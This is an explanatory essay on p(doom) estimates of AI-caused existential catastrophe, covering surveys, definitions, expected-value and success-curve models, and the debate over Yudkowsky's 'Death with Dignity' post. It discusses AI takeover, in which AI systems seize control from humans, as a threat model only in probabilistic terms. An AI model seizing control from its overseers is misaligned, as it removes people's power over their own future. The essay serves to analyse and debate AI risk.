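# High p(doom) estimates and the value of partial progress in AI safety

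## What does a p(doom) estimate say, and what does it leave out?

P(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes an existential catastrophe, i.e., human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Published figures run from below 1% to well above 90%. Many of the high estimates are based on a scenario called AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Much of the research on preventing takeover concerns alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend.

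People with high p(doom) estimates disagree about the value of partial progress, meaning any measure that lowers the risk without removing it. Some put the risk at 50% or more and still work on measures that would lower it by a percentage point or two. Others give similar estimates but consider such measures nearly worthless. Judging whether the size of the risk can settle this dispute requires knowing what the published estimates measure.

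### Current estimates

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people said 70% or more.

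The question did not mention AI. Most attendees were presumably thinking mainly of AI, but one wrote that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technological advance, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. The 25% is therefore an upper limit on the group's median p(doom). Attendees also read "disempowerment" differently. One did not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still shape events, even if today's humans are gone. Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said would not necessarily make the future bad.

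Critics objected more to the sample than to the wording. One guessed that the invited circle represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and complained that attendees had received memos arguing for particular priorities before they answered. An organizer replied that many had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. Another critic said such gatherings tend to miss several camps, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect extinction, and academic machine learning, where people worry less. A third noted that people who doubt the danger rarely become leaders in AI safety. These biases do not all push the figure in the same direction, though the last one surely raises it. The 25% describes the views of one professional community and should not be treated as "what experts think."

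AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* draws on a much broader sample. It is the fourth round of a survey of people who publish at leading AI venues, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When the survey team pooled three versions of the question (1,489 respondents), 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The team had written to 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth replied. Frontier AI companies publish less and less at these venues, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

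The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates. In the 2023 round, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Researchers can also give a sizeable p(doom) without being pessimistic overall. In the same round, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction (Grace and Stewart, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

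Named researchers gave their own estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he was giving a personal view and called the risk from today's models low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, with no time span reported, and called that "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, also with no time span, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians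 obsolete?* (2026). Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35% in an online exchange over the summit results. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave no number in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, but called the death of everyone on the planet the most likely outcome.

Nanda and Irving both appear in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, whose interviewees are an even more selective group than the summit's. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade concedes that they are not representative, because it found them through its own contacts and those who agreed were mainly people with something to say.

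Globaia's *How It Could Go* lists low estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament alongside newer ones. In the tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance, and AI experts gave it 3%.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that predictions of doom fail this test. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, partly agrees. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and a single future will neither confirm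 nor refute an estimate of 25%, so p(doom) figures are degrees of belief. Khlaaf's objection is a strong argument against their precision but a weaker one against using them, since someone who declines to name a number still has to decide how much caution is worthwhile.

The recurrence of 10% should not add much confidence in the figure either. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 large language models and got a median of 10.0%, with far less spread than among humans, probably because the models repeat published estimates. People read the same surveys, so the estimates from Hubinger, Hinton, Nanda and the median AI researcher may not be independent.

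### How the definition moves the number

Globaia counts at least four questions that people answer when they state a p(doom): whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will simply go very badly. Time spans vary as well, and they matter more than they seem to. If P is the probability of a disaster over n years and p a constant yearly probability, then

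1 − P = (1 − p)ⁿ

Assuming a constant yearly rate, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is roughly 1 in 95 per year, and the summit's 25% by 2100 is roughly 1 in 260. Hubinger's lower figure thus implies a yearly risk well over twice as high, and for a narrower outcome, since it covers only extinction. The constant rate is a simplification, because many researchers expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superhuman systems. The median from AI Impacts' survey can't be converted to a yearly rate because the survey question sets no date.

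Paul Christiano's 2023 estimate shows most clearly that the outcome matters. Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, broke his estimate into parts. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability (2023) |
|---|---|
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |
| AI takeover, by any route | 22% |
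| AI takeover by systems that humans build | 15% |
| AI takeover later on, by smarter systems that AIs build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons around that time, e.g., a more destructive war | 9% |
| Some other irreversible mistake, e.g., a permanent dystopia | 15% |

Christiano's 46% is the sum of his estimates for takeover (22%), mass death without takeover (9%) and other irreversible mistakes (15%). He put the chance that most people die at 20%, made up of 11% with a takeover and 9% without one. A journalist who asked for his p(doom) could accurately have printed 46%, 22% or 20%. Since 11% is half of 22%, his estimates also imply that most people survive in half of takeovers.

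His numbers are now out of date. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He sounds more alarmed there than in his estimates in the table, but the statement doesn't include a number, so nobody can say which row it would change or by how much.

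Lowering the threshold for what counts as a disaster changes the estimate far more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38%. The panels and dates differ, but the lower threshold alone could account for most of the gap, because an event that kills 50 people is much more likely than one that kills everyone.

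Even "takeover" covers outcomes of very different severity. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research, guesses that if a takeover happened, about 50% of the people now alive would die in expectation, and literal human extinction would be about 25% likely. The 50% is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If everyone now alive dies in the extinction cases, those cases contribute 25 of the 50 percentage points. The remaining 25 must come from the other three quarters of takeovers, in which about a third of people would die on average.

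He counts an extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years, and he excludes cases where humans make an informed choice to stop existing or to become something very different. Shlegeris has said he mostly agrees with these estimates. Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% for takeover by Greenblatt's 25% for extinction given takeover yields about 9%. That is close to Hubinger's "greater than 10%," but it allows more time for the extinction. Shlegeris and Hubinger may therefore hold nearly the same view of the danger, though a reader who saw only "35%" and "10%" would conclude that they disagree by a factor of three or more.

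Suppose a measure left the chance of takeover unchanged but cut the expected share of people killed in a takeover from 50% to 40%. Shlegeris's 35% estimate would stay the same, but if takeover happened, about 800 million more people would live, on average. Whether that counts as progress against "doom" depends on whether "doom" means the loss of human control or the loss of human lives.

### The safety work already inside the estimate

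Most p(doom) figures are unconditional estimates of how likely the catastrophe is, so they already account for what people are expected to do about it. Someone who gives a figure of 25% has factored in the alignment research, regulation and public alarm that they think will come. The figure doesn't measure the risk if safety researchers stopped working, or the risk that would remain if they did everything they could.

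A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another occurs. Greenblatt's estimates are conditional on takeover (deaths given takeover), and estimates can also be conditional on human effort. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put human extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. This may not be a gloomier view than Irving's 50%, because Williams's unconditional figure could be far lower than 70% if he thinks a slowdown is likely and would be effective.

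A pair of estimates, one with mitigations and one without, is more informative than a single estimate. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks under two scenarios. They judged that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual, and that five did with pragmatic mitigations. These numbers do not carry over to p(doom), because "catastrophic" here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of existential. The paired format would still be useful for p(doom), because it shows how much difference experts think mitigations would make.

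A single unconditional number hides that difference. To take an invented case, suppose two researchers both think there is a 25% chance that the world makes a strong safety effort and a 75% chance that it makes a weak one. The first thinks the risk is 80% with a weak effort and 40% with a strong one. Weighting each risk by the chance of its scenario gives

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

Suppose two people both report a p(doom) of 70%. The first thinks strong safety efforts would lower the risk by 40 percentage points compared with weak ones, while the second thinks the risk is 70% either way. They could agree exactly on the level of risk and still disagree about whether the effort is worthwhile.

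A low estimate also leaves out how much the risk depends on safety work. A person might say 5% because they think the problem is easy, or because they expect thousands of capable people to work hard on a difficult one. In the second case, anyone who cuts back because the risk is only 5% is removing the effort that the estimate depends on.

Conditional estimates can show a high risk in worlds where people try hard to reduce it, even if trying hard helps a great deal. If governments imposed a strict slowdown, for example, they would probably do so because something had frightened them, and their fright would itself be evidence of danger. A decision-maker wants to know how much the extra effort would change the risk, with the difficulty of the problem held fixed.

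Nanda puts the probability of extinction at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania, he also says he would leave his job if he did not believe that his work directly reduces the risk. That belief does not follow from his estimate, and it would not follow from an estimate of 1% or 90% either. It depends on a separate judgment about how much people's efforts can change the risk.

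## How can the risk be high and a small reduction still be worth a lot?

The standard way to put a value on a change in risk is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose the future is worth V if humanity avoids existential catastrophe and nothing if it doesn't, and let P be the probability of avoiding it ("survival" for short). The expected value of the future is P × V, and a measure that raises P by ΔP adds

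ΔP × V

The level of risk does not appear in this expression. Reducing the risk from 90% to 89% adds 0.01 × V, and so does reducing it from 10% to 9%, if V is the same in both cases. V may differ if a world in great danger has a worse future even when it survives. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, either reduction saves 80 million lives in expectation.

A fall in risk from 10% to 9% feels bigger than a fall from 90% to 89% because people tend to think in ratios. The first removes a tenth of the danger, and the second only a ninetieth. But if you count survival instead, the second change is bigger, because the chance of survival grows by a tenth rather than a ninetieth. Neither ratio affects the gain in expected value, which depends on the absolute change in risk, and that is one percentage point in both cases.

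This also means that people don't need a high p(doom) to care about reducing it by a percentage point. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* was written by someone whose estimate is 2.76% over 15 years. A percentage point is worth the same at any starting level of risk, but it may not be equally hard to remove. Removing one might be easy at 10% and impossible at 90%, or the other way round.

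### The success curve

A success curve plots the probability of survival against the amount or quality of effort. People often draw it as an S, i.e., flat at the bottom, where effort is too weak to matter, steep in the middle, and flat again at the top, where success is nearly certain. The usual formula is the logistic function

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x stands for effort. Its slope is

dP/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = P(1 − P)

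The slope times V is the marginal value of effort, or the gain from a little more of it. On this curve x is also the log odds of survival, ln(P/(1 − P)), so equal steps along the x-axis multiply the odds of survival by the same factor. Some people who expect doom treat raising the log odds as a goal in its own right.

| Chance of survival | p(doom) | Slope P(1 − P) | Gain from doubling the odds of survival |
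|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.0099 | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 95% | 0.0475 | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 13.3 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 16.7 points |
| 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 8.9 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0475 | 2.4 points |

The curve has the same slope at 20% and 80% survival. If it is right, someone with a p(doom) of 80% and someone with a p(doom) of 20% should value a small improvement equally, at nearly two thirds of what it is worth at 50%. Larger improvements are worth more to the pessimist, because the curve gets steeper as the chance of survival rises from 20% to 50% and flatter as it rises from 80%. The level of risk matters a great deal only near 0% or 100%. The slope at 1% or 99% survival is about a sixteenth of the slope at 20%, so someone with a p(doom) of 99% or 1% has some reason to find small improvements disappointing.

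In AI safety the argument goes back to *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI. Amber has invested in a company that builds drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Coral, a security expert, thinks the company's leader will never make the drones secure, because he pictures his system working but never failing. Amber pleads that raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% would still be very valuable. Coral answers that hard work multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds of failure against success are 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If a project has a 15% chance, though, she thinks it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement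 in the odds would take such a project from 15% to 47%.

So the dialogue supports giving up on some long shots and working hard on others, and readers who apply it to AI have to decide where AI falls on the curve. Coral's "0.0%" is also a weaker reason to give up when extinction is at stake. Her fivefold improvement raises the chance of success by about four in a million, which saves 32,000 lives in expectation if 8 billion are at risk. She may well be right to abandon the drones, but only because her time would do more good elsewhere.

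Nobody has measured the success curve for AI safety. Yudkowsky gives no data for it, only Coral's remark that success probabilities often follow this shape. The formula also doesn't connect x to anything countable, such as researchers, dollars or months of delay. A more general version, P = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), has slope kP(1 − P), where k sets the steepness. Two people who think k is 0.1 and 10 can agree that survival is 20% likely and still differ a hundredfold about the value of effort. The comparison between the table's rows holds only if k is the same for everyone and a year of work moves x as far in a desperate situation as in a promising one.

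### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a different model in 2014 for one-off research problems such as economical fusion power. He assumes that solving each problem takes a fixed amount of resources, its difficulty D, and that spending less achieves nothing. Since nobody knows D in advance, the chance that spending z solves the problem is the probability that D is no greater than z.

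Cotton-Barratt had in mind problems that people can keep working on until they solve them. With AI there may be a deadline, namely the arrival of systems dangerous enough to cause the catastrophe. If z is the effort the world makes before then, doom means that the difficulty exceeds the effort:

p(doom) = probability that D > z

A little extra effort helps only if D lies just above the present effort, z. The marginal value of effort is therefore V times the probability density of D at z, which is roughly the probability that D falls in a narrow band around z, divided by the band's width. P(doom) is the total probability that D is above z, whether by a little or a lot. Moving some of that probability from just above z to far above it would lower the marginal value of effort but leave p(doom) unchanged.

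Suppose Ana and Ben both put p(doom) at 80%. Ana thinks alignment is either trivial (20%) or impossible (80%). She expects no gain from doubling the effort, or even multiplying it by a thousand, and no loss from halving it, as long as someone still does the trivial work.

Ben has no idea how hard the problem is. He thinks the solution could take anything from 100 to 10 million researcher-years, and he spreads his probability evenly over those five orders of magnitude. He expects the world to put in 1,000 researcher-years before the deadline, which is one order up from the bottom, so survival has a probability of one in five. Doubling the effort to 2,000 covers another 0.30 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), and

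0.30 / 5 = 0.06

Doubling the effort lowers Ben's p(doom) from 80% to 74%. Halving the effort would raise it to 86%, and a tenfold increase would lower it to 60%. By Ben's figures, the doubling that Ana considers worthless saves 480 million lives in expectation. Ben is not especially hopeful about what more effort would achieve. Someone who also saw a 20% chance of avoiding doom with current effort, but was sure that ten times the effort would be enough, with the probability spread evenly up to that point, would expect a doubling to lower p(doom) by 24 percentage points.

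Cotton-Barratt recommends Ben's even spread as a rough default for people who cannot say what order of magnitude a problem's difficulty has. If the difficulty lies between a and b, the chance of success with effort z is log(z/a)/log(b/a), so every doubling of effort within the range adds the same number of percentage points, whatever the current p(doom). He does not claim that the spread is ever exactly right. It fails, for instance, if a slow but reliable method exists and the effort it requires is known, because much of the probability then bunches at that level of effort. The next unit of effort is worth far more just short of that level than anywhere else.

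The S-curve is a special case of the difficulty model. If the logarithm of D follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, then the chance of success plotted against the logarithm of effort is exactly the logistic curve, and P(1 − P) is a density. Using the S-curve therefore assumes that difficulty has a single most likely value, with the probability falling smoothly on either side. Ana thinks the difficulty lies in one of two ranges with a gap between them, so she has no reason to accept the table.

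Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gives some reason to start out thinking more like Ben than like Ana. He finds that the value of extra research is roughly the size of the benefit divided by current annual spending, multiplied by a tractability term, p/ln(y/z). Here p is the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y, and z is total spending so far. For fusion, he guesses a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's total. That comes to about $22 of benefit per dollar. If the chance of success were only 10%, the return would still be more than $4 per dollar.

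Because the answer depends on the logarithm of the required spending, a bad guess about that spending rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of ten or so. Cotton-Barratt allows exceptions for problems that are impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and for problems so far out of range that no plausible effort will solve them soon, like sending people to other stars. People who think partial progress is nearly worthless because effort cannot change the risk need to believe that alignment is like one of these. A p(doom) of 80% is compatible with that belief but gives little support for it.

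The model treats resources as interchangeable, so it leaves out the possibility that effort fails because it goes to the wrong approaches. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies someone who divides a fixed budget of effort among approaches of unknown quality and can succeed only through the good ones. If most alignment work follows bad approaches, doubling all of it could achieve much less than Ben expects, even if the problem itself is not especially hard.

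### The size of the risk and one person's chance of averting it

No individual can double the world's effort, so someone choosing a career needs to know what their own contribution would do. The chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe is very small, and critics say that acting on it amounts to falling for Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but the benefit is so large that a naive expected-value calculation favors handing over the wallet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation.

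Defenders of AI safety often reply that the comparison to Pascal's mugging can't apply to them because p(doom) is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that the relevant number is instead the probability that you make the difference. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, as high as many p(doom) estimates, but paying is still foolish because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

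This seems right, and it applies the distinction between Ana and Ben to a single person. Thornley adds that the probability is high enough in AI safety, since the outcome is still open and almost everyone is within about four social connections of a president or the head of an AI company. This argument is weaker than the one about the coin, because a short chain of acquaintances doesn't show how much influence a person can have through it.

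One commenter objected that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what society or the US government should do. Thornley conceded that in this case the missing premise (if the risk is high, the world can probably avert it) is safe enough to leave unstated. He may have conceded too much, since Ana accepts the high risk and denies the premise. Another commenter pointed out that many tiny contributions can add up. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point, and that reduction is lost if each of them decides one in a million is too small to bother with. This answers critics who object to small probabilities as such, but not those who think the contributions add up to nothing.

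People routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, as Lewis (2023) notes in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. He puts the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash below one in a million per flight, and a pilot who skips a pre-flight briefing would probably be fine. Yet people admire pilots who prepare diligently for emergencies they will probably never see, and nobody calls this Pascal's mugging. That charge would be more apt for a calculation that multiplies a 10^-20 chance by a payoff of 10^40. Aviation is an imperfect comparison, though, because AI safety has no similar record to check. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so their precautions prevent actual crashes and investigators can count them.

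### Pricing one chance in a million

Several people have tried to estimate how much one career in AI safety reduces the risk. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures this in microdooms, each a reduction of one in a million in the probability of existential catastrophe. It uses three models, which the author calls extremely naive, and assumes throughout that the risk is above 20%.

- If a safety workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing (logarithmic) returns, one more career on top of the current 350 averts 49 microdooms.
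- If growth from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 points in a straight line, one more career averts 10.
- If the 350 people already cut the risk by 10 points and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect, the median person averts 31 and the average is 286.

In each model the author guesses the total effect of the field and divides it among people. Ana would guess a total of zero, so her result would be zero. The result also depends on the size of the field. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a university student's estimate from 2026, counts roughly 1,100 people in AI safety. With that number, the first model gives about 16 microdooms instead of 49.

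*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* introduces a calculator built on Cotton-Barratt's methods. Users estimate the total risk, the share of bad scenarios that doubling the safety community would avert, and the community's eventual size. The creators hoped the answers would be correct to within a few orders of magnitude. One commenter said they had gone from being confused about one probability to being confused about two other quantities. The creators also suggest that a career with much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe is probably a poor use of one person's share of influence over the future, since fewer than 10 billion people are alive and together they seem to have a lot of it. Even the lowest of the microdoom estimates is 100,000 times higher than 1 in 10 billion.

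Putting a price on a microdoom is easier than estimating how many a career averts, but the prices vary widely. One microdoom corresponds to about 8,000 of the people now alive. An effective global health charity needs about $5,000 to save a life, which would put the value of a microdoom at $40 million. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes a one-in-a-million reduction worth $10 to each American, or about $3.4 billion for the US population alone. According to *Thresholds 1*, contributors to an online forum were willing to pay around $1 billion for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, or $10 million per microdoom, although the person who first posed the question called such figures off-the-cuff. These are all estimates of what averting a microdoom would be worth, not what it would cost.

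Economists run into the same difficulty at the scale of whole countries. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives a formula in which the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk, and the value of life relative to a year's consumption. With deliberately low inputs this gives

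0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

or a little under 2% of GDP. The size of the risk appears here because Jones measures effectiveness in relative terms, as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Multiplying the two gives a change in probability, so his formula agrees with the simpler expected-value argument.

In his main model, Jones assumes that spending can remove half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP for a decade. To allow for uncertainty, he also varies how much of the removable risk a year's GDP would remove, from none to 99%. That range is also an assumption, and Jones notes that spending nothing can be optimal when the risk is low and spending is ineffective.

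In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk from AI entirely, even at the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's very low estimates of that risk. They conclude that the world is underinvesting colossally in AI safety, but this follows only if more spending would make AI safer.

The 2026 student estimate shows how much depends on this input. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research cuts the risk by 5% of its current level. The author took the idea from a forum comment and says nobody has measured the figure. The author estimates that the whole field's effect could be 0.03 or 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on that figure, but has since found errors in other inputs and no longer stands by the final result. If research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion,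 effort also becomes more valuable as the risk rises, which is not true in Ben's model or in the upper half of the S-curve's risk range.

| Assumption about a doubling of effort | Fall in risk from 80% | Fall in risk from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts the risk by 5% of its current level | 4.0 points | 1.0 point |
| It doubles the odds of survival (an S-curve) | 13.3 points | 8.9 points |
| Difficulty is spread evenly over five orders of magnitude | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
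| The problem is either trivial or impossible | 0 | 0 |

At a given level of risk, the choice of row matters more than any plausible disagreement about the number of lives at stake today. Experiments can't directly settle which row is right, since *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* lists randomized trials of risk reduction as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. People choose a row based on their beliefs about alignment, the institutions doing the work, and how much time is left.

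## Should people who expect doom aim to improve the odds?

Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue left readers to decide where AI falls on the success curve. In April 2022 he gave his own answer in a post announcing "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, and that its chance of survival was so low that doubling it would only take it from 0% to 0%. Because people find it hard to keep working on those terms, he proposed the easier goal of helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity in log odds of survival, so a project that doubles a negligible chance of survival earns one bit of dignity even if everyone then dies.

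Coral gave up on the drones when their odds were this bad, which seems to contradict this view. But she could spend her time on a better project, whereas nobody can move to a planet with better odds.

Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for the advice. He hoped for a "miracle", a surprise that would make the problem easier than his model implied, and he thought people could prepare for one without knowing what it would be. For instance, he wanted a trustworthy team that could run large machine learning experiments without publishing them, since taking advantage of any lucky break would probably require such a team.

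Much of the post warns against two mistakes. One is to plan only for a convenient, improbable world. Someone with a far-fetched scheme may reason that everyone is dead if it fails, so they might as well assume it will work. Yudkowsky objects that people keep making such assumptions. After three independent ones that are each 10% likely, a plan applies to one possible world in a thousand, and the planner has probably lost count of the assumptions. The scheme also takes resources from work that could help in the world as it probably is.

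The other mistake is to do something desperate or unethical because the stakes are so high. People who reason this way, he argued, count the obvious benefit and overlook the other consequences, like someone who robs a bank to help the poor and ignores how robberies damage trust. He rejected lying about the danger for the same reason. If a real opportunity appeared, people would need to coordinate quickly, and they would have no reason to believe anyone who had been deceiving them.

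One commenter replied that only the outcome counts: "Nature grades us upon what happens, not how hard we try." On this view, people should break ethical rules if doing so adds even a 1 in 100,000 chance of human survival. The objection has some force, because that chance would save 80,000 lives in expectation. But nobody can estimate such a small effect well enough to know whether it is positive. If the same act also has a 1 in 50,000 chance of discrediting work that would have succeeded, it does more harm than good in expectation.

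The post appeared on April 1 and ends with an imagined reader asking whether it is all a joke. Yudkowsky answers "of course," then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later, and several actual readers could not tell what he meant. A MIRI colleague explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. The pessimism was sincere, though "0%" was imprecise, and MIRI had not given up. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with Yudkowsky. In a survey a year earlier, five of its researchers gave estimates of the risk ranging from 66% to 98%. Writers still often cite the post when discussing his views. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, opens with the post and calls it "ostensibly" a joke.

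### What log odds are good for

Log odds, the x-axis of the success curve, are usually counted in bits here. That means taking the logarithm in base 2, so that each extra bit doubles the odds of survival. Two gains of one percentage point can then look very different:

From 1% to 2%: log₂[(2/98) / (1/99)] ≈ 1.01 bits

From 50% to 51%: log₂[(51/49) / (1/1)] ≈ 0.06 bits

By expected value the two gains are equal, but in bits the first is about 18 times as large.

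Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked counting in log odds because it helps people with different p(doom) estimates talk to each other. He imagined a great success in alignment theory that might cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano would say the risk had halved, while Yudkowsky would say it had barely changed. In log odds, however, the change is 1.17 bits for Christiano and 1.01 for Yudkowsky, so they nearly agree about how much the work achieved and disagree mainly about how much remains to be done.

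He also sketched a model in which this agreement is exact. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds a threshold T, and the quality it will achieve follows a logistic distribution with mean m and spread s. Then, in natural logarithms,

log odds of survival = (m − T) / s

Work that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds, whatever the threshold T is. A pessimist who thinks the threshold is very high can therefore agree with an optimist who thinks it is low about how much the work adds.

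Another commenter compared the problem to a combination lock with an unknown number of dials. Finding the first digit provides log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information, however many dials remain. The comparison assumes that everyone can recognize a correct digit, but people in alignment often disagree about whether a result is progress at all. Measuring progress in bits doesn't resolve that disagreement.

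The model also depends on its logistic curve. Under Ben's even spread from the previous section, the six percentage points he expects from doubling effort amount to 0.49 bits of log-odds if he starts at 20% survival and 0.35 bits if he starts at 50%.

Log odds may also help with motivation. Most people feel nothing about a change from 0.001% to 0.002%, but they can care about the same change when it is described as a gain of one bit. One defender of the post said the word "dignity" works in a similar way, because people can often tell which of two plans is saner and more serious even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero.

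### Why log odds cannot replace expected value

If someone knows the current chance of survival and is choosing between two improvements whose effects are certain, maximizing probability and maximizing log odds lead to the same choice, because log odds rise whenever probability does. The two goals can lead to different choices when people are unsure how bad the situation is, and everyone in this debate should be unsure.

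Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Project A would help only if the chance is 1%, raising it to 2%. Project B would help only if the chance is 50%, raising it to 60%.

| Project | Average gain in log odds | Gain in overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| A (1% to 2% in the grim case) | 0.51 bits | 0.5 points |
| B (50% to 60% in the hopeful case) | 0.29 bits | 5 points |

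Someone who maximizes average log odds picks A, although B saves ten times as many lives in expectation. A commenter made the same point without numbers, arguing that a pessimist trying to maximize expected value has reason to favor actions that help if the pessimism is wrong, while one maximizing log odds does not. The researcher who picks B still believes the grim case is just as likely and has only noticed that effort achieves less there, so they are not making the mistake of planning for a convenient world.

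Another commenter noted that this goal can make people avoid information. If the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the overall chance is 0.55%, or −7.50 bits. Learning which is true changes the score to either −9.96 or −6.63 bits, with an average of −8.30. The expected score therefore falls by 0.8 bits even if nothing else in the world has changed. Someone who cares only about the score would prefer to stay ignorant, which conflicts with the post's theme of facing reality.

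Yudkowsky replied by comparing log odds to a gambler's bankroll. A gambler who expects many more bets should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, because going bankrupt would end the game. In the same way, people who expect many more chances to improve the situation should collect gains that build on each other. He wrote that this rule is for the short term, and that in the long run "you play for absolute probabilities." The commenter was not fully convinced, and argued that if you expect a series of gains to get humanity out of danger, your current estimate of the chance of survival should already include them, so it should not be near zero.

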